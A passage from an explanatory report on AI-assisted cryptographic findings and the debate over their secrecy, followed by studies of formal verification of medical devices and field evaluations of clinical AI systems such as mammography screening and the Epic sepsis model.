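Its other main recommendation is cryptographic agility, which means designing systems so that one algorithm can quickly replace another. Some equipment, however, keeps its built-in encryption for its entire working life, as Sabin (2026) notes in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*. Agility also requires alternative algorithms. NIST has chosen HQC, which uses different mathematics, as a backup for ML-KEM, and the review group wants NIST to prioritise more such alternatives, even if they are slower.

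Ryan advised people who already use ML-KEM or ML-DSA to do nothing for now. He thought a mistake in a hurried change of keys or algorithms was more likely to expose their data than the new attack was. His warning against rushing away from ML-KEM is consistent with the group's advice that people still using older encryption keep moving to it. Ryan and the group could both rely on published papers, and within two days the outside experts had largely agreed on what those papers meant for users.

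### The findings that nobody published

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) told the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use. The same day the NSA and two other US agencies issued a calmer joint statement, saying they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". They did not name the algorithms or the companies. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed a faster transition. Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026) reports that British officials also confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery.

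Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies wrote that the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, were unrelated to the lattice papers and posed no immediate threat to the public. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they found the weaknesses. They also moved up the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

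That last decision is the best public evidence that the companies believe their own warning, because they will bear the consequences if it is exaggerated. But outsiders can't audit the findings as they audited the lattice papers, because they have no theorem to read or code to run.

Cryptographers instead studied the wording of the NSA's advice. The agency had told operators to look for several kinds of encryption, including all elliptic curves except two large ones, P-384 and P-521. Elliptic-curve schemes protect most web traffic, usually with 256-bit curves such as P-256 and X25519, which experts had expected to take about 2¹²⁸ steps to break. The list did not include RSA. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded that the 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than anyone had thought. He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because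 the NSA mentioned no advance in quantum computing.

Garrett (2026) points out in *What do we do with keys?* that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each type, so leaving one off its approved list does not mean it considers that algorithm insecure. This weakens Valsorda's argument about any single curve, but he had other clues. For instance, the NSA had previously advised against hybrids but now accepted one that combined X25519 and ML-KEM, which suggests it wanted people to use whatever was already available.

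People with other sources of information gave conflicting advice. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that the company had been briefed. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that P-256 was broken in the cryptographers' sense, which can mean simply that an attack is faster than it should be. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advice. NIST (2026) said it was confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing the results Anthropic had reported. Soghoian notes that NIST's statement seems to refer to the published lattice papers, not to the secret findings.

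| Source | 256-bit elliptic curves | RSA |
|---|---|---|
| NSA advice | On the list of things to look for | Acceptable in root certificates, with 3,072-bit keys |
| Valsorda | Probably broken or much weaker | Possibly fine for now |
| Prince | Assume they are affected | Assume it is affected |
| Schneier's source | P-256 is "broken" | Not mentioned |
| NIST | Not named | Not named |

The disagreement about RSA has practical consequences. Valsorda advises replacing key exchange first, because an eavesdropper can record messages now and decrypt them later. Signatures are harder to replace, since a computer that still trusts one weak root certificate will accept anything an attacker forges with it. Where ML-DSA isn't yet available, he suggests 3,072-bit RSA or P-384 as a stopgap. An administrator who believed Prince would consider either stopgap a waste of effort.

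Suppose, for illustration, that hurrying costs a bank an extra $2 million and adds a 1% chance of a $50 million outage, for an average cost of $2.5 million. If an attack would cost the bank $100 million, hurrying is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of an attack by more than 2.5 percentage points. The administrator can estimate the bank's own costs, but cannot estimate that reduction without knowing which algorithms are weak and what resources the attack requires. Soghoian fears that many organisations will now rush in a panic through changes they had planned to make over years, and that important systems will fail in the process.

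### Could the companies prove that they have an attack?

A company can demonstrate an attack without explaining it. In elliptic-curve cryptography, a public key is a point on a curve, and the private key is the secret number that produces it. Outsiders could derive a point from an unpredictable public source, such as the next day's newspapers, so that nobody knows its private key. If the company then published that key, anyone could check it in a fraction of a second.

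This works only if the company has enough computing power to run the attack. An attack that cut the work of breaking P-256 from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2¹⁰⁰ would be a historic result and a good reason to migrate, but nobody could demonstrate it on a full-sized key. Demonstrating it on a smaller curve would be less convincing, since older methods can already break small curves.

A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, might let the company support its claim without disclosing its algorithm. In principle, the company could write a formal proof that the algorithm breaks P-256 in at most 2¹⁰⁰ steps, then prove in zero knowledge that it has such a proof and that a kernel accepts it.

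This plan has several weaknesses. The company would need a formal proof of the running time, but cryptographers often estimate running times from experiments. Running a kernel inside a zero-knowledge system would add a lot of computation. Outsiders would have to audit the statement, especially its definition of a step and whether it limits memory. And if the hidden proof exploited a soundness bug, nobody could see it, because a zero-knowledge proof is designed to prevent inspection. People could find the trick in the false Collatz disproof in July because they could inspect it.

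Either demonstration would also reveal which algorithm is weak, and the companies offered neither in their statement of 5 December. A demonstration might show that P-256 is weak, but it could not support the companies' more reassuring claims that ML-KEM is strong and that no foreign government has found the same attack.

### Arguments about secrecy

The argument for withholding the method is that nobody can take it back once it is public. Programmers can often fix a software bug within days, but replacing an algorithm across the internet takes years, and during that time anyone with enough computing power could use a published attack. Replacing the algorithm also does not protect messages that someone has already recorded. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, which is true only if attackers do not learn of them just as early.

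Secrecy can provide that time only until someone else finds the same thing. The HAWK attack cost $100,000, which is little for a government or a large criminal group. Peikert describes three papers that appeared within about three days of one another in August. All three used the same basic technique to improve a lattice algorithm that had not changed in 11 years, and at least some of their authors acknowledged help from AI. When many people put similar questions to similar models, they may well get similar answers at about the same time. Secrecy is therefore much more useful over months than over years.

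The case for withholding the algorithm's name is weaker. Naming it would tell attackers where to look, but Valsorda published a plausible guess within hours of the NSA's advice. Attackers can easily act on a guess, while a bank needs more certainty before it replaces thousands of certificates. Keeping the name secret now protects very little if the guess is right, and if it is wrong, some organisations are hurrying to replace the wrong algorithm.

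Soghoian also objects to who gets to decide. As he understands it, the experts who know the details have promised to keep them secret and risk losing access if they speak. The NSA, which breaks codes as well as protecting them, has been the most useful source of technical information, although many cryptographers distrust it. The US government has a process for deciding whether to disclose security flaws it discovers, but he believes the process favours secrecy and probably does not cover flaws in mathematics. He says the NSA may already have known of the weaknesses, but accepts that nobody without access to classified information can tell.

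### Proposed limits on the research itself

Secrecy may soon cover the search for findings as well as the findings themselves. By 30 November OpenAI's chief research officer had told staff to stop using its AI on mathematics that might break encryption, according to a report in *The Information* quoted in int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026). On 7 December Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) carried a Reuters report that the NSA was considering sweeping restrictions on such research by AI companies. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* lists possible rules, including security clearances for sensitive work and limits on what commercial users can ask AI models to do. The NSA might also see findings first. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused work, according to Constantin's *NSA AI cryptography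 curbs* (2026), which cites Reuters.

Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, argues that halting this research at AI companies could leave consumers, businesses and the government itself more exposed. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who maintains that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Supporters of limits can point out that a model able to find attacks for researchers can also find them for criminals. Both companies are adding safeguards against this, but safeguards on public models are different from a halt to the companies' own research.

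A halt would also cut off evidence for the replacement standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which are trustworthy only to the extent that capable people and machines have tried to break them and failed. If American companies stop trying, or report only to the NSA, everyone else will move to these standards knowing less about them than they might have. Security clearances could also exclude many of the people best able to judge the results, including the review group's members in Europe and Asia.

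## Studies of proofs about medical devices

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses on six known occasions between June 1985 and January 1987, causing deaths and serious injuries (Leveson and Turner, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, 1993). Hospitals in the United States and Canada had only 11 of the machines. Feitelson's lecture on that paper, which has the same title, attributes the overdoses to race conditions, faults in which the outcome depends on the exact timing of events, here the operator's input. According to Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015), the Therac-25 had no hardware separate from its computer to stop the beam if the software went wrong. Thirty years later, Leveson warned in *The Therac-25* that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

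Researchers have since applied formal proof to radiotherapy machines, infusion pumps and insulin controllers. They found dangerous faults, usually when a proof failed, but most of the versions they verified were prototypes or simulations.

### A beam that has to switch off

The University of Washington treats some tumours with a neutron beam. Its engineers rewrote the beam machine's control software after the machine had run for over 30 years without a serious dosing error caused by the machine or its controls. In *Investigating safety of a radiotherapy machine using system models with pluggable checkers*, Pernsteiner, Loncaric and colleagues (2016) set out to prove one property of the new system. During treatment, the beam must turn off if any setting, such as the couch angle, moves outside the tolerance in the patient's prescription, unless the operator has overridden the check.

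The team began with a model of the whole machine that specified what each component should do. A program then looked for a sequence of events in which every component worked as specified but the beam stayed on when it should have been off. It checked all sequences of up to ten events, enough to cover every known treatment scenario. An early search found a failure in which the network lost a message, so the team had to add the assumption that the network never loses messages.

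The team then needed evidence that the real components matched the model. An automatic prover checked the control software. For the relays, the network and the moving parts, an expert reviewed the documents and signed a statement. A computer checked the logic of the resulting assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence. Hardware relays can cut power to the beam, but when a setting drifts, the software has to open them, which is the arrangement Leveson warned about.

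The most serious fault concerned the gantry, which rotates around the patient and aims the beam. Its angle readings run slightly past a full circle, so the software had to treat 0° and 360° as the same position. The programmers' arithmetic did this by treating any two angles equally far from 180° as the same. A test of 0° and 360° would have passed. But a gantry at 200° would also have satisfied a prescription for 160°, since both are 20° from 180°, and a gantry at 270° would have satisfied a prescription for 90°, with the beam entering from the opposite side.

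The engineers had noticed this fault early in the software's first production run, but told the researchers only that something was wrong with the gantry angle. The prover found a reading and a prescription that exposed the fault. This was a fair test of the method, although the fault was already in the working machine.

The engineers did not know about another fault. Their software gave correct results only because of a bug in a library it used. According to the library's documentation, one operation included the last item in a range, but the installed version left it out. The researchers had built their prover from the documentation, so it reported an error. If the engineers had upgraded to a corrected library, the beam might have failed to turn off.

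The model includes an operator, who may override the check, but it doesn't include a patient, so the theorem still holds if a doctor prescribes the wrong angle and the machine delivers it exactly. Of the systems in these studies, this one came closest to being a proved device in use. After the engineers fixed the gantry fault, the full check passed, and repeating the check takes less than an hour.

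### The FDA's generic pump

An infusion pump delivers a drug into the body at a set rate. From 2005 to 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving these pumps, and companies carried out 87 recalls, according to *Toward the model-based development of a GPCA reference implementation* (Lee, 2011). In response, the agency began to develop generic safety models that manufacturers could use as a reference, a project outlined in its *Infusion Pump Software Safety Research*.

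*Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software* (Kim, Ayoub and colleagues, 2011) reports proofs about a model of a pump that lets patients press a button for an extra dose of painkiller. The team, which included FDA staff, translated the model for a model checker, a program that examines every state a model can reach. They proved, for example, that the pump never accepts a request for an extra dose while it is testing itself at start-up. Their model of the user lets anyone press any button at any moment, so the proved properties hold however patients and nurses behave.

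The team could prove only 20 of the FDA's 97 safety requirements. Another 23 needed details that the model lacked, 31 could be checked only on a working pump, and the last 23 were vague or concerned the pump's surroundings.

Some of the 20 requirements also became weaker when translated into formulas. One forbids extra doses while the pump is sounding an alarm, but the formula in the paper covers only the alarm for an unknown drug. The team may have checked the other alarms without listing them. Another requires an alarm when the calculated volume of drug left in the pump falls to a set level. The model did not include that calculation, so the team proved only that the alarm sounds after a signal indicates a low volume. A pump that miscalculated the volume could satisfy the theorem and still run dry without an alarm.

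A tool then generated C code from the model. The team wrote by hand the code that connected it to the buttons and motor, and tested this code instead of proving it correct. Most of the faults that the bug hunts found in verified distributed systems were in this kind of connecting code. Kim and colleagues ran the finished software on hardware from a used pump, and it remained a prototype.

### A decimal point that disappears

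Masci, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Formal Verification of Medical Device User Interfaces Using PVS*, analysed the code of a pump that a manufacturer had already sold. They translated about 2,000 lines of C++ into the language of the proof assistant PVS and tried to prove that pressing the decimal point key always either registers a decimal point or produces an error message.

The proof failed because the pump does not allow fractions in numbers of 100 or more. Once the display shows 100, the pump ignores the decimal point key without alerting the user. It then adds the next digit to the end of the number, so someone who types 100.1 gets 1,001. The analysis also revealed three related faults.

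| What the user types | What the pump does | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| 100.1 | Registers 1,001 | None |
| 200.1 | Rejects the number | "HIGH", although the limit is 1,200 |
| 9.9.1 | Registers 9.91 | None |
| 10.09 | Registers 10 | None |

The upper limit of 1,200 catches most of the tenfold errors. If the user types 120.1, the pump reads 1,201 and rejects it. Among numbers with one decimal place, only those from 100.1 to 120.0 let the error through. A tester who tried a few typical values could easily miss that range, but the proof attempt covered every sequence of keys. In one reported incident, a nurse who meant to set a pump to 130.1 millilitres an hour set it to 1,301.

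The team confirmed all four faults on the actual device. The same key sequences caused similar problems on another manufacturer's pump. The pump they analysed is no longer sold in the United States, and they did not produce a proof for a repaired version.

In *The Benefits of Formalising Design Guidelines*, Masci, Rukšėnas and colleagues (2015) asked whether a nurse can tell from a pump's display alone what the next key press will do. They formally defined a pump as "predictable" if, whenever two histories of key presses lead to the same display, pressing the same further keys also leads to the same display. This study required a more detailed model of the user. Because interruptions are common on hospital wards, they assumed a nurse who knows the pump's rules perfectly but remembers nothing about earlier key presses.

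Both commercial pumps modelled failed verification because pressing the same key from the same display can give different results. When the Alaris GP shows 10, its fast "up" key may change the display to 11 or to 20, depending on how long the user has held it down. On the B. Braun Infusomat Space, a user can reach a display of 0.1 with the cursor on the tens digit. Pressing "up" should then give 10.1, but if the pump has stored an earlier value in its hidden memory, the display changes to 10.

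Failing this test is weaker evidence of danger than the missing decimal point is, because a real nurse may remember holding the key down and will probably look at the new number. Masci and colleagues proved that certain design changes, such as removing the variable step size, would make the pumps predictable. They proved this only for their mathematical models of the pumps, and they do not report that either manufacturer adopted the changes.

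Hospital engineers have also used these methods during development. In *Safety analysis of software components of a dialysis machine using model checking*, Harrison, Drinnan and colleagues describe checking the controller of a new dialysis machine for children as part of its risk analysis.

### A proof about a patient's blood sugar

An artificial pancreas sets its own insulin rate, so a proof about its effects needs a model of the patient's body, unlike a proof about a pump whose rate a nurse sets. A sensor measures the patient's glucose, a controller calculates how much insulin to give, and a pump delivers it. The usual target range is 70 to 180 mg/dL. High glucose causes damage over years, while low glucose can lead to coma or death much sooner.

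Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Glycemic Safety Tube*, designed a controller and proved on paper, without a proof assistant, that it always keeps glucose within this range. The proof applies to patients whose bodies follow a simple model with three changing quantities: glucose, insulin in the blood, and the delayed effect of that insulin. The patient's characteristics must stay within known ranges, meals must not add glucose faster than a set limit, and the controller's estimates must be accurate enough and its settings must satisfy several inequalities.

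The proof shows that glucose always turns back at the edge of the range. In the model, glucose g changes each minute by

S × (b − g) − X × g + meals.

Here b is the patient's baseline glucose, S is how strongly the body pulls glucose back towards b, and X is the current effect of insulin. The paper uses b = 80 and S = 0.028. At 70 mg/dL, with no meal, the body raises glucose by 0.028 × 10 = 0.28 mg/dL a minute, and insulin lowers it by 70X. Glucose therefore rises if X is below 0.004.

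Suppose a simpler, hypothetical controller guarantees only that the patient has at most 5 mU/L of extra insulin in the blood when glucose reaches 70. With the paper's average values, the effect of that much insulin builds up to X = 0.0026, and it is proportionally larger in a patient who is more sensitive to insulin. The designer assumes that no patient's sensitivity is more than 30% above average.

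| Insulin sensitivity | Fall caused by insulin at 70 mg/dL, per minute | Net change per minute | Where glucose settles if the insulin remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.18 | +0.10 | 73 |
| 1.3 times average | 0.24 | +0.04 | 71 |
| 2 times average | 0.36 | −0.08 | 67 |
| 3 times average | 0.55 | −0.27 | 63 |

The first two rows are within the assumed range, and glucose stops falling before it drops below 70. This proves the theorem "glucose never falls below 70 if sensitivity is at most 1.3 times average". The theorem does not cover a patient with three times the average sensitivity, whose glucose keeps falling. It is still true, the software has no bug, and a proof assistant would accept the proof. Singh and colleagues note that sensitivity also varies within one person over a day, so a patient may start the morning inside the range and leave it by the evening.

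A patient whose sensitivity is outside the range the theorem covers will not necessarily come to harm. In this example, a patient with 1.5 times the average sensitivity is outside that range, but their glucose would still reverse direction. In one of Singh and colleagues' simulations, their own controller kept the glucose of a patient with three times the nominal sensitivity within the target range throughout.

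The choice of model mattered more than the sensitivity. When the team tried the controller on a standard simulator with 13 changing quantities instead of three, six virtual patients who ate three meals a day spent an average of 6.6% of the time above 180, or about 95 minutes a day, which the theorem had ruled out for the simpler model. None of the six fell below 70, and they spent an average of 93.4% of the time in range, well above the clinical target of 70%. Singh and colleagues describe a proof for the larger model as an open problem. They have yet to account for delays in the sensor or in insulin injected under the skin, and they have not tested the controller on people.

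Singh and colleagues' theorem also does not cover patients who add a dose of insulin by hand, because their model includes only the insulin that the controller orders. *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security* (2026) points out that people with an artificial pancreas often give themselves extra insulin for meals.

### What a runtime monitor adds

A runtime monitor is a program that runs alongside a device in use and checks whether stated conditions hold. In *The Future of Safety for SaMD*, Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) recommend that manufacturers list every assumption behind a proof and use runtime monitors to check the ones that nobody has proved.

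For the invented controller, the monitor could use the theorem. If glucose is at 70 and the patient's sensitivity is in the assumed range, glucose should start to rise. If it keeps falling, some assumption must be false. The monitor could then stop the pump and display a message to eat some sugar, without first identifying which assumption failed. Without the monitor, the controller would keep calculating doses for a patient the proof does not cover.

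By the time the monitor acts, the patient's glucose is already falling. The pump can stop delivering insulin but cannot remove what it has delivered. A better monitor would estimate the patient's insulin sensitivity all day and act earlier, but it would also raise more false alarms. Any monitor also depends on its sensors. If a faulty sensor reads 110 mg/dL when the true value is 65, both the controller and the monitor may fail to detect the low glucose.

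The device also needs a safe response when the monitor detects a problem. A radiotherapy machine can switch off its beam, but an artificial heart has to keep pumping, so Malhotra and colleagues describe one that hands control to a backup computer. Engineers then have to verify the backup and the handover too.

### Neural networks and AI-written specifications

Engineers can specify a maximum drug level, so they can prove some properties of a neural network that chooses doses. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) trained a network to dose an antibiotic and verified a property of its inputs and outputs. The property implies that automated dosing never takes the drug above its therapeutic range, however long treatment lasts. Checking single steps can establish this kind of guarantee. If every safe drug level leads to a dose that keeps the next level safe, a patient who starts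 at a safe level will stay within the safe range.

Anyone who relies on this proof has to accept its model of how the body absorbs and clears the drug. The upper limit also doesn't ensure that a patient gets enough antibiotic, since a controller that never gave any would satisfy it. Sirman and colleagues trained the network on synthetic data that imitated doctors' decisions, and they present the system as a case study.

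AI can also help write the specification. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) had an AI model translate 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine into logic, five times each, and used a solver to check whether the versions meant the same thing. The versions differed in meaning for 12 requirements. For instance, the translations differed on whether a permitted temperature range of 33 to 40°C included 33 and 40. After the model reworded the 12 requirements, all their translations agreed. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because one model may misread a sentence the same way five times.

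The solver also found a problem that a person reading the requirements one by one could easily miss. One requirement covers the case where the pressure in the patient's venous line falls below a limit. Another requires the pressure to always stay at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit. If both are treated as facts, the low pressure can never occur, so software that ignored it would still meet the specification. Hall and Eiers leave it to an engineer to decide whether one of the requirements is too strong.

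All of this work is research, and Malhotra and colleagues report that most manufacturers of artificial organs still rely on testing. Some of these researchers work for a company that sells formal verification, which gives them a reason to emphasise the weaknesses of testing, but nothing in the other studies suggests that proof is routine either. No published account describes a medical device in use whose safety depends on an AI-written proof that nobody can read, so for now this is a possible future risk.

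A manufacturer might build a device on one of the open-source libraries for which Claude has written no-crash proofs, and cite the proof in its safety documents. If the library reads prescriptions from a file, the manufacturer also needs to know that it reads the right dose, which a no-crash proof does not show.

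## Trials and field studies of clinical systems whose reasoning cannot be read

Nobody can prove that a program that reads mammograms is correct, so "verified" here means that someone has tested it on patients or their records. Researchers use several kinds of test to answer different questions.

| Study design | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Whether using the system changes the outcomes the trial measures | Other outcomes, other hospitals and later versions |
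| External validation on another hospital's records | How well the predictions match what happened there | Whether acting on the predictions helps anyone |
| Audit of the prediction target | Whether the system predicts what its users need | Whether a better target would improve patients' health |
| Experiment with deliberately wrong advice | Whether doctors follow it | How often they do so in ordinary work |
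| Comparison before and after introduction | Whether performance changed | Whether the system caused the change |

### The Swedish mammography trial

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support. The software gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read each mammogram that scored 10, and one read each of the others.

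The trial mainly tested whether AI would lead to more interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that did not detect them. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or 12% fewer with AI. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference was not statistically significant. But the trial only had to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did so.

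Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. In both groups, it cleared 98.5% of the women who did not have cancer. AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' performance.

The higher detection rate is hard to interpret. Sánchez reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Adding the interval cancers gives about 8.0 known cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.8 without it. Because the groups were randomized, both should have had about the same rate of cancer, so about 1.2 per 1,000 women in the group without AI probably had a cancer that nobody had found yet.

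Later screening may find some of these cancers at a less treatable stage. Others might never cause harm, and finding them, known as overdiagnosis, would lead to unnecessary treatment. The trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer. Sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for those that had yet to spread into surrounding tissue, which is somewhat reassuring because the latter are more likely to be harmless.

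None of these results depends on knowing how the software calculates its scores. If it relies on a shortcut, such as a label on the image, the results already include any missed cancers or false alarms that the shortcut caused in these clinics. A similar screening programme could reasonably use the same software in the same way. London had this kind of case in mind when he argued for judging opaque systems by their accuracy. But the trial cannot show that a shortcut would be equally harmless with other equipment.

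Studies in other countries also found more cancers with AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that a German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, while the rates in Denmark were 8.2 and 7.0. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* calculates an average across the Swedish trial and two others but advises readers not to use it, because the trials were designed to answer different questions. One tested whether AI could replace one of the two radiologists, which is not how the Swedish clinics used it.

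### A sepsis alarm that was usually wrong

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a model to predict sepsis, which hundreds of US hospitals adopted. Epic reported that the model had a probability of 0.76 to 0.83 of ranking a patient who develops sepsis above one who does not, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

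In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, and it scored only 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, it flagged 33% of patients with sepsis and 17% of patients without it.

These figures may suggest that an alert is more likely to be right than wrong, but sepsis occurred in only 6.6% of the stays. Of every 1,000 patients, 66 had sepsis, and the model flagged about 22 of them. It also flagged 17% of the other 934, or about 159. The share of alerts that were correct was therefore

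22 ÷ (22 + 159) ≈ 12%.

The share depends heavily on how common sepsis is. The table keeps the sensitivity and specificity fixed and changes only the prevalence.

| Patients with sepsis | Correct alerts per 1,000 patients | False alerts per 1,000 patients | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 13 | 163 | 7% |
| 6.6% | 22 | 159 | 12% |
| 12% | 40 | 150 | 21% |

The model's accuracy also varies between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists results from nine hospitals in a 2023 study. The model scored 0.72 in a hospital where 4% of patients had sepsis, but only 0.54 in one where 12% did. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* adds that the model did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses.

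According to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic objected that the Michigan team had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more patients, and the choice of threshold cannot explain the low score of 0.63, which takes every threshold into account. Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. That is a real benefit, but the model flagged 18% of all stays, so staff would have had to respond to about 38 flagged patients for each of the 183.

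The scores differed mainly because Epic and the Michigan team disagreed about what the model should predict, which is a specification gap even though the system has no formal specification. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had already acted. Karandeep Singh, a member of the team, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

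Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92, close to or above Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86, and beat the first version at every site. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version.

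The 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count available, because the new model is unreliable in that hour without one. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the rest means catching only about 42% of all cases. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

Epic's own performance figures for its models are sometimes accurate. Patel and colleagues combined independent tests of its model for predicting patient deterioration and got a score of 0.79, almost the same as Epic's 0.80. For a model that predicts who may need end-of-life care, they got 0.76, well below Epic's 0.89. A hospital cannot tell from Epic's figures alone whether they are accurate.

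### Predicting cost instead of need

A system can also fail its users even when it predicts its target accurately. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) showed this for a commercial program that helped health systems choose which patients with complex needs should get extra care. The program predicted how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

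Suppose, with invented figures, that two people have equally severe diabetes, but one sees doctors regularly and will cost $12,000 next year, while the other has trouble getting care and will cost $7,000. Even if a program predicted both costs perfectly, a hospital that used it to offer extra care to everyone above $10,000 would leave out the second patient, who may need it more.

In the United States, health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the program's scores with the health records of 49,618 patients and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. They calculated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Sánchez notes that this figure comes from a simulation, not from a hospital that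 made the change.

According to Omar in *Unabashed Bias*, the manufacturer defended the program as accurate for its original purpose. This may be true, but it does not address the criticism. More tests of how well the program predicted costs would only have confirmed that it worked as designed, just as a proof confirmed that the sorting program always returned a sorted list.

Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms* quotes Obermeyer as saying that the manufacturer, the hospitals and the doctors all failed to notice the problem. Finding it required comparing the scores with a measure of illness, and an individual doctor seeing one patient at a time does not have such a measure. The problem could be found without knowing how the program reasoned, although Omar points out that its opacity made the cause harder to identify. When the researchers retrained the program to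 predict a combination of health and cost, the bias fell by 84%, according to HealthExec.

### Doctors who follow wrong advice

Hospitals usually leave the final decision to a doctor, who is supposed to notice when the system is wrong. But people tend to accept a machine's recommendation even when there is evidence against it, a tendency called automation bias. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into standard categories of suspicion. With each mammogram they saw a suggestion that they believed came from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

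| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures do not show how much AI harms doctors' performance in practice. The radiologists always received a suggestion, so the experiment compares good advice with bad advice but cannot show how they would have performed without any. They also knew that no patient would suffer from a mistake, and 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, far more than with a real system.

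A rough calculation shows why wrong advice can do so much damage here while AI still improved screening in Sweden. Suppose that inexperienced radiologists would be right 70% of the time without help, an invented figure, and that good and bad advice change this to 80% and 20%. If a proportion e of the advice is wrong, they are right on average

80% × (1 − e) + 20% × e

of the time. This is more than 70% as long as e is less than one in six. A system that is wrong once in 50 times would therefore help these radiologists overall, and they would still miss most of the cases it got wrong.

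Later experiments have mostly confirmed that wrong advice misleads doctors, but their results differ on whether it misleads experts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans, on some of which AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the falsely marked scans as normal without AI, but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as normal in both cases, though with only 30 readings in each group, the study could easily have missed a smaller effect on them. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment with chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

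A system can also mislead doctors by failing to mark a cancer, because a missing mark gives them nothing to question. Sánchez reports on a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had AI. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

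Doctors may also judge an image correctly and still act on a machine's wrong estimate. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists saw wrong estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorized correctly, they changed the patient's treatment plan to fit the wrong estimate.

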